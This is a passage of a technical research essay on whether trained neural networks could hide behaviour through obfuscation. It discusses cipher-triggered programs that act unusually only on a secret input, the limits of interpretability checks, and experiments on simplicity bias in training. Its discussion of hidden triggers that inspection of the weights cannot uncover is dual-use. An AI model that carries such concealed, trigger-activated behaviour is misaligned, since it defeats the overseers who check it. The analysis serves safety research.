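A recent result makes the function somewhat less secure. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October. Roughly, the hypothesis was that the worst-case time to solve a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of constraints, each on three switches, grows exponentially with *n*. Inverting Goldreich's function is a puzzle of nearly the same form, and known reductions between such puzzles imply that it also takes less than exponential time. A designer might therefore need longer inputs. The function could still be one-way,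 because that requires only that no polynomial-time method can invert it.

### Fifty-six bits that nobody can settle

Programs can be much smaller still if the aim is only to prevent anyone from proving what they will do. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

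In the busy beaver search, volunteers look for the machine of a given size that runs longest before stopping. To confirm the winner, they must establish which other machines never stop. For machines with six states and two symbols, one of the obstacles is a machine called Antihydra. Its transition table has 12 entries with 25 options each, so it takes only 56 bits to specify.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces the machine's behavior to a loop that takes eight lines of Python. The loop starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then multiplies the number by 1.5, rounding down. It stops if the counter ever reaches −1. In the first six steps, the number goes from 8 to 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, while the counter goes from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9.

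The counter seems certain never to reach −1. After 2^38 steps, or about 275 billion, it was above 137 billion. If odd and even numbers came up like coin flips, the chance of it ever falling to −1 from there would be less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000. But by the end of October 2026, nobody had proved that it never does. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 machines as undecided at that time, counting equivalent machines as one, although AI had helped settle many of the last thousand or so.

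A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) points to a somewhat larger program, a machine with 230 states that stops if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, contradicts itself. Written in the same way as Antihydra, it takes about 4,500 bits. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, nobody can prove that from the axioms of ZFC.

These machines are less worrying for neural networks than they might seem, because a single pass through a network always ends. Open-ended loops arise only when a model's outputs become its next inputs, as when a language model writes text.

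People can also predict Antihydra's behavior with great confidence despite having no proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is often very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. ARC would instead assume that there is no hidden structure until somebody points some out. Under that assumption, one can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros and predict that Antihydra never stops.

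For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash such as MD5, ARC doesn't expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random. Treating the Speck program above the same way gives about a 1 in 2^128 chance that a random input triggers the unusual behavior. This estimate is good for random inputs, but it gives no protection from someone who already knows which input triggers the behavior.

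### The shortest code for an ordinary job

A preference for short code can also make ordinary computations harder to read. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that takes a piece of machine code and looks for the shortest code that does the same thing. It tries each instruction from a chosen set, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one gives the right outputs on a set of test inputs.

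Massalin's main example is the sign function, which returns −1 for negative numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive numbers. A standard compiler turned it into nine instructions. Most programmers would compare the input with zero and jump depending on the result. This typically takes eight instructions, though clever programmers can manage with six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps.

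It relies on the carry flag, a bit in which the processor records whether the last operation overflowed. In the table, *x* is the input and *y* is a second number whose starting value doesn't matter.

| Instruction | *x* = −5 | *x* = 0 | *x* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double *x*, which pushes its sign bit into the carry flag | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Replace *y* with *y* − *y* − carry | *y* = −1 | *y* = 0 | *y* = 0 |
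| Negate *x*, which sets the carry flag unless *x* is zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Replace *y* with *y* + *y* + carry | *y* = −1 | *y* = 0 | *y* = 1 |

The final value of *y* is the answer. *Superoptimizer* (Cox, 2008) shows that three instructions are enough on Intel processors, because one instruction can replace the first two.

Massalin calls such programs "startling" and their logic "really convoluted". No single instruction in the sign program corresponds to checking whether *x* is negative or whether it is zero, as a programmer's comparisons would. However, Massalin explains the program in only one paragraph, and found it "not difficult" to check the superoptimizer's results by hand because they were only about 4 to 13 instructions long. Some tricks also recur. For example, the first two instructions of the sign program also appear in the program for absolute values,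 so a reader who has worked them out once can recognize them there.

It is hard to say whether much longer programs of this kind would also be readable, because the search time grows exponentially with length. Massalin's computer took several hours to reach 12 instructions. Massalin had to find the longest program, which converts eight-digit decimal numbers to binary, in three pieces.

One of Massalin's observations supports the simplicity argument. The tests for the sign function covered a few chosen values and then every whole number from −1,024 to 1,024, out of more than four billion possible inputs. A program could have passed them all and still failed on another input, but Massalin had never found an incorrect program that passed such tests. A special exception for a rare input usually takes extra instructions, so the shortest program that passes the tests is unlikely to contain one.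 This is only modest evidence about networks with billions of weights, because a program of a dozen instructions has little room for exceptions anyway.

### What a 2,000-bit cipher would cost

Suppose a cipher takes 2,000 bits, including a stored number to compare with its output and the code that connects its parts. A network with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 billion bits, eight million times as many. Even at Qiu and colleagues' rate of about one bit per weight, the network is 500,000 times larger than the cipher, so it has enough space to contain one.

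A penalty on program length might discourage obfuscation. Some idealized theories of inference halve a program's initial probability for each extra bit, so 2,000 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 2^2000, or about 10^602. Any of 2^128 stored numbers would work equally well, but even their combined probability is lower by a factor of more than 10^563.

Even under this rule, training could favor a cipher that improved predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. In the same theories, each bit a program saves in encoding the training data doubles the program's probability. If a cipher somehow saved one bit per billion words, it would save 10,000 bits over ten trillion words of text, five times the penalty. But if it made no difference to any output during training, it would save nothing, and the full penalty would apply.

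This matters only if training acts as though it applied such a penalty, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does so in any simple way. One is that the size of the penalty depends on the language. The 2,000-bit figure assumes a language that already has loops and arithmetic. A network would need separate layers for each of the 32 rounds of the larger Speck. By a rough count, the rounds and the calculation of their keys take nearly 30,000 logic gates, or about 300,000 weights at ten weights per gate. If training penalized each weight by one bit, the factor would be 2^300,000 rather than 2^2,000.

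Gradient descent also starts with billions of random weights, so if a computation could use some of them unchanged, training would not have to learn those bits. And because gradient descent moves in small steps, it could be even less likely to find a short program than the program's length suggests if no series of helpful steps leads there, while a much longer program could be easy to reach.

### Whether training would find one

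The best reply to these examples is the same as the one for a cryptographer's obfuscator. A half-built cipher does not lower the loss, so gradient descent gets almost no signal toward a complete one. The models that Finzi and colleagues trained failed to learn even rule 30, which takes only eight bits to specify.

The existence of a short, hard program is very weak evidence that training would find it. Cryptographers designed Speck and Goldreich's function. Antihydra and the sign program came from exhaustive searches up to a certain size, which work without any signal that they are getting closer. Gradient descent can't follow a designer's plan or try every possibility in the time available.

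The reply is much less convincing when the task itself rewards a computation that happens to be hard to reverse. Multiplication is the simplest case. Training on arithmetic rewards a network for learning to multiply, and even partial success, such as getting only the last digit right, lowers the loss. The network then computes a candidate one-way function, even though nobody rewarded the network for being hard to invert.

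Worked examples can also provide the missing signal. A model that sees only the inputs and outputs of the cipher Speck has almost nothing to learn from, but each round is just a few rotations, additions and XORs. If the training text shows the numbers after every step, the model can learn each operation separately. A language model can then carry out the cipher in writing, one round at a time, without needing enough layers to do it all in a single pass.

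Repeating simple steps is sometimes enough to make a program resist analysis. Each step of Antihydra is elementary arithmetic that a model could learn from ordinary exercises, but nobody knows how to determine the result of repeating the steps forever. Similarly, a model that plans by applying simple rules many times may be impossible to predict without running it, even though training rewarded only the rules and the quality of the plans.

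Finally, developers might reward unpredictability itself, for example by training models to bluff against opponents that learn to anticipate their moves. They could do this without intending to hide anything from people who read the weights. But such training gives little reason to expect a full cipher, because a player can usually stay unpredictable with a much cruder source of randomness.

In most of these cases, the hard computation would do little to prevent someone from checking the network for dangerous behavior. A model's ability to multiply large primes would hinder that check only if something important depended on whether a product matched a particular number. Training would have to reward that dependence as well as the multiplication.

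Some legitimate tasks do reward such a connection. Computer systems commonly store fingerprints of passwords instead of the passwords, and let a user in when the fingerprint of the entered password matches a stored one. A network could not realistically learn this from examples of accepted and rejected passwords alone. But if it had already learned the fingerprint function from worked examples, it could learn to compare the result with a stored list. Someone who fully understood its weights would know how it checks passwords, but could not work out a well-chosen password that it would accept.

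## Experiments on which functions networks learn

The first premise of the argument is that ordinary training favors functions of low complexity among those that fit the data. Most tests use networks so small that researchers can list every output or repeat the training many thousands of times. These tests support the premise well, but it is less clear what causes the bias and what "simple" means. Both questions affect how strongly the premise supports the conclusion that trained networks are not obfuscated.

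### A hundred million random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, began with untrained networks. Their main example has seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units, one binary output and about 2,000 weights. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits, one for each combination, specifies the function the network computes. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can compute nearly all of them. When the researchers trained it on each of 1,000 randomly chosen functions, it reproduced every one.

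They then drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Some functions appeared many orders of magnitude more often than others, and the frequent ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

Their main measure of complexity comes from file compression. The Lempel-Ziv method reads a string from left to right and cuts off a piece each time it reaches a sequence that has not appeared before. The number of pieces indicates the complexity. The string 0101010101010101 splits into three pieces: 0, 1, and a remainder that only repeats what came before. The string 0001101001000101 splits into six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. Other measures gave the same pattern, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function.

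Valle Pérez and colleagues summarize the pattern with a bound on the probability P(f) that random weights compute a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the measured complexity and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. For this network, a was about 0.38 and b about 0, so ten more units of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about 14. The bound is only a ceiling. A complex function has to be rare, but a simple function can be rare too.

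The same bias appeared after training. The researchers trained the network on half of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other half. For any training half, 2^64 functions fit the data, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test half. When the correct function was simple, the trained network found much simpler functions than this random learner and made far fewer mistakes.

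### Gradient descent against random guessing

These results suggest an explanation in which gradient descent plays only a small part. If most of the weight settings that fit the training data produce simple functions, then almost any method of finding such a setting will usually arrive at a simple function. A closely related idea, the volume hypothesis, holds that most of the settings that fit the training data, measured by volume in the space of all possible weights, also do well on new data.

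One test compares gradient descent with guessing, which means drawing random weights until some happen to fit the training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it on 10,000 images from a million random starts and recorded how each trained network labeled 100 further images, which can be labeled in 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) ways. Guessing weights would have taken far too long, so they approximated it by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of very wide networks with random weights.

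The training runs and the random draws agreed closely. The two samples shared 913 labelings, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the training runs and 99.96 percent of the random draws. The frequency of a given labeling usually differed between the samples by less than a factor of ten. The trained networks mislabeled 1.88 percent of the test images on average, and the random draws mislabeled 1.61 percent. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement with other versions of gradient descent, with pictures of clothes and with movie reviews.

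This experiment is good evidence about typical outcomes, but the worry about obfuscation concerns rare ones. A million runs provide little information about results that occur less than once in a million. The experiment also treats two networks as having the same function if they agree on the 100 test images, so a network with a special response to one image in a billion would almost always count as identical to one without it.

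A Gaussian process only approximates real networks, so later researchers looked for ways to sample the networks themselves. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) sampled networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1, the smallest of which has 75,958 weights. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time. The algorithm is more likely to accept a flip that leads to a level of accuracy it has visited less often. The correction required to make it visit every level equally often shows how many networks there are at each level. The longest run took 645 hours.

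The table shows the smallest network's results on two image datasets with ten categories each. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit every training image.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothes, random | Clothes, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

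Pakman and colleagues use these figures to reconcile two earlier experiments. In one, with at most 32 training examples, guessed networks did clearly worse than trained ones. In the other, with far more data, the typical network that fit the data often did about as well as a trained one. They argue that both results hold because the advantage of gradient descent shrinks as the amount of data grows. For digits, the advantage fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points.

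How convincing this is depends on the measure. For digits, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the trained network's advantage grew. For clothes, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent therefore seems to contribute something of its own, at least up to 600 images, by favoring functions that do better on new images. Such functions tend to be simpler on data like these, although this experiment measured only accuracy.

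### What happens when the bias weakens

In most of this work, the bias toward simplicity was a fixed property of the network, so it was hard to show that the bias was responsible for good results. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, adjusted the bias by changing the size of the starting weights. They returned to functions of seven switches and used a network with ten layers of 40 units, each of which passed its sum through an S-shaped curve called tanh. With small starting weights, the network behaves much like the one from 2018. The bias becomes weaker when the starting weights are large enough to put the network in what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which slight differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer.

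The effect is larger than one might expect because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the total for level K is proportional to 2^K × 2^(−K/2) = 2^(K/2). Functions of complexity 20 are then together 32 times as likely as functions of complexity 10, and the most complex levels account for most of the probability.

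In the experiment, 100 million random draws of small weights produced functions spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. With weights eight times as large, complex functions dominated, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as an average one. The difference remained after training. In one test with 10,000 attempts per network, training never gave the small-weight network a function with a complexity much above 70, or the large-weight network one much below 70. The large-weight network also made many more mistakes on simple targets. Larger starting weights and more layers also led to more errors on handwritten digits and small color photographs.

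The first premise therefore holds for the settings that developers normally use, but not for every use of gradient descent. A developer could depart from those settings by accident, but would probably notice, because a network without the simplicity bias does badly on new examples when the underlying pattern is simple.

### One simple feature among 250

Other researchers have tested the premise by giving a network several ways to get the right answer. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, whose theorem about an artificial dataset came up earlier, also describes experiments with up to 250 features, each of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. For one feature, a single cut-off separates the two classes. For each of the others, the classes lie in five alternating bands, so a classifier needs four cut-offs. The paper treats a feature as simpler if the boundary between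 the classes has fewer straight pieces.

After training, the researchers scrambled some of the features and measured how well the network could still rank examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score stayed at 1.00 when they scrambled all 249 complex features, but fell to 0.50 when they scrambled the one simple feature. The networks learned the complex features perfectly when the simple one was missing.

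Four standard image networks also relied entirely on the simpler feature when the pictures combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. They used only the digit, although one of them could classify 95.4 percent of the vehicles correctly when given only the photographs. In a third experiment, the simple feature predicted the right answer only 95 percent of the time, while each complex feature always did. The networks still used the simple feature, and their accuracy stayed at about 95 percent.

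*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), gives a theory of when networks should switch from a simple rule to a complex one. As with the 2,000-bit cipher, a complex rule is worth learning only once it saves more bits in encoding the data than are needed to describe it. In the paper's experiments on partly artificial data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features along the same path as an ideal compressor.

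The third experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* does not fit this theory well. Its simple feature gave no information about the labels of a tenth of the examples, so encoding those labels takes about 0.1 bit per example on average. The more accurate rule needs a few extra cut-offs, which take perhaps 100 bits to describe. An ideal compressor would switch to that rule after roughly a thousand examples, but the networks kept using the simple one. At least on this artificial data, the simplicity bias was stronger than compression alone would justify.

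This is encouraging for someone who hopes that networks are simple, but a simple network may still be unsafe, because the rule it learned may be the wrong one.

### Transformers, language models and reinforcement learning

Almost all language models are transformers, an architecture that lets each position in a text use information from earlier positions. Nobody can list such a model's output for every possible input, so the evidence comes from small transformers and from indirect signs in larger ones.

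A common measure in this research is sensitivity, the number of input bits that change the output when flipped one at a time, averaged over random inputs. With three input bits, a function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1. A majority vote has 1.5, because each bit matters only when the other two disagree. Parity, which outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd, has the maximum of 3, because every flip changes the output. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites several studies that find a bias toward low sensitivity in transformers, and one that finds the bias stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, an older architecture that processes a sequence one item at a time.

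In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared the two architectures on data with errors in the inputs. In one task, the correct output was the majority vote of five particular bits out of 20, but some of the input bits had been flipped at random. With 300 training runs for each architecture and a modest number of errors, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM. On randomly chosen functions of a few bits, the transformers usually failed. They learned functions that were close to the best possible guess from the faulty data but differed from the true function. The true function was often more sensitive, so the bias sometimes led the transformers away from it, as with the 95 percent feature.

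Another line of research follows the order in which networks learn. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of the training process, reports that image classifiers first learn the average of each class, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more complicated relationships. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the same progression in language models, which early in training approximate the frequencies of short runs of words before they fit more complex structure. Although this shows that networks learn simple patterns first, it does not show that the final function is simple, and a model that can write a working program has plainly learned much more than word frequencies.

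*Position* also raises the possibility that the bias lies partly in the data. Networks might favor whatever patterns occur unusually often, and the patterns common in nature or in the data people collect might happen to be simple. An experiment in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) supports this suspicion in one setting. It uses random sequences in which each symbol depends either on the previous symbol alone or on the previous three. The simpler kind is a special case of the more complex kind, so both rules fit the simpler sequences. Transformers trained on both kinds used the simpler rule when it was enough. Transformers trained only on the complex kind used the complex rule even on the simpler sequences, so the preference for simplicity within a sequence had to come from the training data.

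There is much less evidence about reinforcement learning. *SimBa* (2024), which proposes a network design for reinforcement learning agents, notes that the complexity of trained agents is difficult to compare because their data change as their behavior changes and training is erratic. The paper therefore measures the complexity of untrained networks, relying on earlier studies, including the one from 2018, which found that it correlates with the complexity of trained networks. This is reasonable for choosing a design, but it doesn't measure what agents learn. Since developers use reinforcement learning to train models to pursue tasks, this is a serious gap in the support for the first premise.

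### Architecture or gradient descent?

Untrained networks also show the bias, which fits the earlier suggestion that it comes mainly from how networks are built. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a network cause it. They gave random weights to networks with two inputs, computed the output at each point of a grid, and displayed the result as a grayscale picture. A simple function looks like a smooth gradient and a complex one like fine-grained texture. They measured complexity in three ways: how much rapid variation the picture contains, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compresses.

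The activation function, the fixed rule that each unit applies to its sum, mattered most. The popular ReLU rule leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Almost all random networks with this rule computed simple functions, no matter how many layers they had or how large their weights were. With tanh or a sine wave, complexity rose steeply with the number of layers and the size of the weights. Connections that let a signal skip a layer lowered complexity, as did a step that rescales the signals within each layer. Both are standard in transformers. Multiplying signals together, which transformers also do, raised complexity. Adding more units per layer had no effect.

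Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, its outputs looked like static, and although gradient descent could train it, it was useless in practice. They also generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens each from an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, using new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and changing the activation function made them more or less repetitive. The follow-up paper *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) concludes that the bias depends on design choices, especially the activation function, and that some tasks benefit from a different bias.

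These differences persisted after training. On a modular arithmetic task, ReLU networks learned the smoothest version. On the two versions that varied more rapidly, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples, while some networks with other activation functions succeeded. An architecture with a bias toward simplicity didn't end up with a complex solution even when gradient descent started from a complex function.

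The architecture seems to supply most of the simplicity bias. Networks with random weights show it before any training, and the results of training closely resembled those of random sampling in one large experiment and partly did in another. Gradient descent adds to the bias when data are scarce, but can work against it when only a complex function fits the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the number of training steps rose almost in proportion to the target's complexity, whereas the number of random guesses would have risen exponentially.

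The components of today's models mostly bias them toward simple functions. A new kind of component could remove that bias even if gradient descent stayed the same, so the premise needs rechecking whenever developers adopt one.

### Simple for whom?

The experiments use many measures of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions based on the number of straight pieces in a boundary, low frequencies, the number of weights needed, how easily one can read a feature off an untrained network, and description length. Paren finds no consensus among researchers, but expects the measures to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions. Cryptographic functions are carefully constructed, so the measures may disagree on them.

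Parity is the best-known case where the measures differ. Suppose a label is the parity of ten particular bits out of 20. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten bits, so specifying the right choice takes only 18 bits, and the rest of the program takes one line. The function is therefore extremely simple by description length, but a learner that has found nine of the ten bits still predicts the label no better than chance. Paren trained small transformers and plainer networks on such problems and found that both had more trouble as the number of bits grew. The transformers did poorly even with a great deal of data, and when the number of training steps was fixed, more examples could make their results worse.

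Parity also appears to take up little room in weight space. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* cites work showing that, in transformers, highly sensitive functions sit at sharp points, where small changes to the weights spoil the fit. A function can therefore have a short program and still take up little of weight space.

Every function that is common in weight space has a short program, but many functions with short programs are very rare there. Suppose random weights produce a certain function one time in a million. At most a million functions can be that common, so a program could rank all functions by how often the architecture produces them and identify this one by its rank, which takes about 20 bits. The function's description length is then at most about 20 bits plus the bits needed to describe the architecture and the ranking procedure. The program would take an impractically long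 time to run, but description length does not depend on running time.

This gives the argument a better first premise: networks favor functions that are simple for their architecture. These functions are a much smaller class than functions with short programs, and they probably don't include ciphers. In a good cipher, flipping any bit of the key changes about half of the output bits, so with a 128-bit key each output bit has a sensitivity of about 64, compared with 1 for a function that copies a bit. In this respect, a cipher is more like parity than majority vote. So even though a cipher's code fits on two lines, a network should rarely learn it from inputs and outputs alone.

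The claim that networks learn simple functions is true by definition if "simple" just means "easy for this kind of network to learn". Pakman and colleagues similarly object that the volume hypothesis is either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation. To avoid this circularity, researchers need a measure of simplicity that they can compute without training a network. Sensitivity is one candidate, though *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that it has notable drawbacks and proposes disturbing all the inputs at once instead of one at a time.

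### A simple function with a cipher inside

Even a good measure of this kind can miss what matters for obfuscation. The program described earlier uses its input as the key to a cipher, encrypts a block of zeros and does something unusual only if the result equals a stored number. The cipher is highly sensitive, but the function the whole program computes is not, because it outputs 0 for all but perhaps one or two of the 2^128 possible keys.

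With seven switches, a function of this kind outputs 1 for only one of the 128 settings, so flipping a given switch changes the output in two of the 128 cases. Over all seven switches, this gives a sensitivity of 14/128, or about 0.11, compared with 7 for parity and 0 for a function that never changes. Its description is also short, because naming one setting out of 128 takes seven bits. With 128 input bits, naming the exception takes 128 bits and the sensitivity is practically zero. By these measures, the program's function is almost as simple as "always output 0", even though its code contains a complete cipher.

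A bias toward simple functions would therefore do little to exclude this program. The main reason to doubt that training would produce it is that a half-built cipher does not lower the loss. This concerns the path gradient descent takes through the weights, which the experiments on simplicity bias do not measure.

Nearly all of these experiments measure only what networks output. Replacing every trained network with an obfuscated copy that gave the same outputs would not change the results for Lempel-Ziv complexity, sensitivity, frequency or test accuracy. The share of weight space that a function takes up also doesn't distinguish readable networks from obfuscated ones, because it counts every setting of the weights that computes the function. *Position* mentions a partial exception, a study of language models that located a small group of weights predicting each word from the one before.

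The introduction to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* asserts that simpler functions are "inherently more interpretable". The argument that simplicity bias prevents obfuscation depends on this inference. A simple function's behavior can at least have a short explanation. Whether the trained weights resemble that explanation depends on how many of the function's implementations are readable and which implementations gradient descent tends to reach.

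## The same function in readable and unreadable weights

The usual explanation of simplicity bias gives a reason to worry about which implementation of a function training will reach. If training favors simple functions because many settings of the weights compute them, then the setting it finds should be close to a random draw from all the settings that compute the learned function. A procedure that made such a draw would meet the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation.

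### A random draw as an obfuscator

A network with one input *x* and two weights, *u* and *v*, outputs *u* × *v* × *x*. If each weight is a whole number from −6 to 6, there are 169 possible settings. Twenty-five of them always output 0, because either weight can be 0. Eight compute 6*x*: (1, 6), (2, 3), (3, 2), (6, 1) and the same pairs with both signs reversed. Only (5, 5) and (−5, −5) compute 25*x*. Random weights therefore produce some functions more often than others, as in the experiments on simplicity bias.

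Now suppose a procedure replaces any of the eight settings for 6*x* with one of the eight at random. Someone who receives (3, 2) can see that the function is 6*x* but can't tell whether the original was (2, 3) or (−6, −1), because both originals lead to each result with the same probability.

The reasoning works for any function *f*:

1. Fix the size of the network and the number of bits per weight, and list every setting of the weights that computes *f*.
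2. Given any setting on the list, output one chosen uniformly at random from the whole list.
3. Two networks of the same size with the same function have the same list, so their outputs follow exactly the same distribution.
4. No test can then tell which network the procedure started from, however much computing power it uses. The procedure is a perfect iO.

Like the search for the first equivalent circuit, this procedure is far too slow to run. The deduction does not seem to have been published for neural networks, but cryptographers have published a version for reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. In *Circuit complexity and functionality*, Chamon, Ruckenstein and colleagues (2023) compare the equivalent circuits of a given size to the microscopic states of a gas. They write that when all these circuits are equally likely, this "naturally realizes the obfuscation" of each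 one.

They also estimate how many equivalent circuits there are. Suppose a function needs at least K gates and the circuit has N. The N − K spare gates can be pairs that cancel out, each a gate followed by its inverse. With |G| gates to choose from, this alone gives |G|^((N − K)/2) circuits. For ten wires and a common set of 460 gates, 100 spare gates allow at least 460^50 circuits, or about 10^133. A function that needs fewer gates leaves more spare, so simple functions tend to have more implementations.

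Canetti, Chamon and colleagues formalize the idea in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*. Roughly, their definition requires that no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated circuit from a random equivalent circuit of a prescribed size. This is equivalent to iO when the prescribed size is that of the original circuit, and stronger when it is larger. For example, if only one circuit of a given size computes some function, an iO can leave that circuit unchanged, but the stronger definition requires a larger, scrambled version. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) builds on this approach to obfuscate quantum circuits.

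This work also weakens the claim that obfuscation requires an elaborate construction. Canetti and colleagues propose to approximate the random draw by making many small random changes to the circuit, each of which preserves its function. The method uses very little algebra, but its security depends on new assumptions about random circuits, and the researchers concede that one of these may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false.

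### What a random draw would hide

As with decision diagrams, the output of a perfect iO can still be easy to read. In the example above, anyone can multiply *u* by *v*. For larger networks, whether the output is easy to read depends on which implementations make up most of the list.

Reversible circuits are a favorable case for hiding structure. Every gate acts on the data, so spare gates have to cancel out, and in a random circuit they are probably mixed up with the useful ones. A neural network can leave spare units disconnected from the output, so a randomly drawn network might be a small, orderly core surrounded by units that do nothing. Canetti and colleagues chose reversible circuits partly because natural ways of picking ordinary circuits at random don't seem to have the properties they need. A reader could also sometimes learn more from a randomly drawn network's weights than from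 running it and watching its outputs, because the impossibility proof by Barak and colleagues also covers code picked at random.

Real training also does not draw weights uniformly. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favors settings with a small sum of squares. For 6*x*, that sum is 13 for the pair (2, 3) and 37 for (1, 6), so weight decay would favor the first. As with always picking the smallest circuit, the formal conclusion still holds if the choice depends only on the function and the size of the network. The preference for small weights may still make the result more or less readable.

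The conclusion fails if the trained weights depend on the path that training took. Gradient descent starts from random weights and moves in small steps, so the final weights may carry traces of what the network computed along the way. Chamon and colleagues studied a similar limitation in circuits, where each step replaces a short run of gates with an equivalent run of the same length. They argue that some equivalent circuits cannot be connected in any reasonable number of these steps. Otherwise, the list of steps would be a short, easily checked proof that two circuits are equivalent, and most complexity theorists believe that such proofs do not always exist. Their argument does not apply directly to gradient descent, which changes the function during training. But it suggests that a process of small steps may reach only some implementations of a function, depending on where it starts.

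The deduction also deserves less weight because an obfuscator hides how an original program worked, and ordinary training usually has no original. A network trained to imitate another from its outputs alone does have one, but its weights can't reveal anything about the original's internals that the outputs don't. Barak and colleagues make a similar point about watermarks, hidden marks that identify a program's owner. Anyone who can learn a function exactly by running the marked program can write a new program for it without the mark.

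If a function is that easy to learn, obfuscating it protects very little, because anyone who can run the program can make their own copy. Such a copy is less helpful to someone checking a network for rare failures, because a copy learned from examples may lack the exception that matters, and even an exact copy may be no easier to read than the original.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

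In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made copies of this kind and compared their internals with those of the originals.

The originals came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing every pixel's color from its position and its distance from the center. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the user picked one or more as parents. The software then made the next generation by changing weights at random and sometimes adding units or connections. Users had no set target and could build on each other's pictures. The results included a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

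Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as a standard layered one without changing what it computed. They then trained a network with the same layers from random weights, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent to reproduce the picture on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. The trained networks' pictures looked the same as the originals. Because the input varies only in pixel position, any hidden unit's responses to all inputs can also be displayed as a picture.

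These internal pictures were very different in the two skull networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network used only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained copy, none of the 12 layers before the output was symmetric, and their fine, irregular patterns combined into a skull only at the output.

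Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internals "fractured" because separate pieces do work that one piece could do, and "entangled" because a single piece affects unrelated things. They compare this to spaghetti code. In the evolved networks, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the copies, changing a single weight mostly smeared or broke the picture.

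The researchers tested whether the copy looked messy only because they had inspected individual units, when the meaningful quantities might be combinations of units. They displayed the main directions of variation in each layer, which looked only slightly tidier. They also changed weights along random directions and saw the same contrast as before. Networks built entirely from the common ReLU units had disorganized internals too.

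The experiment shows that a function's simplicity does not determine how a network implements it. The evidence that gradient descent tends to produce disordered networks is more limited, since it comes from three pictures and the researchers judged order largely by eye. The evolved networks are also unusual, because people kept breeding from networks whose offspring looked good. This would tend to select networks in which a small change has a sensible effect.

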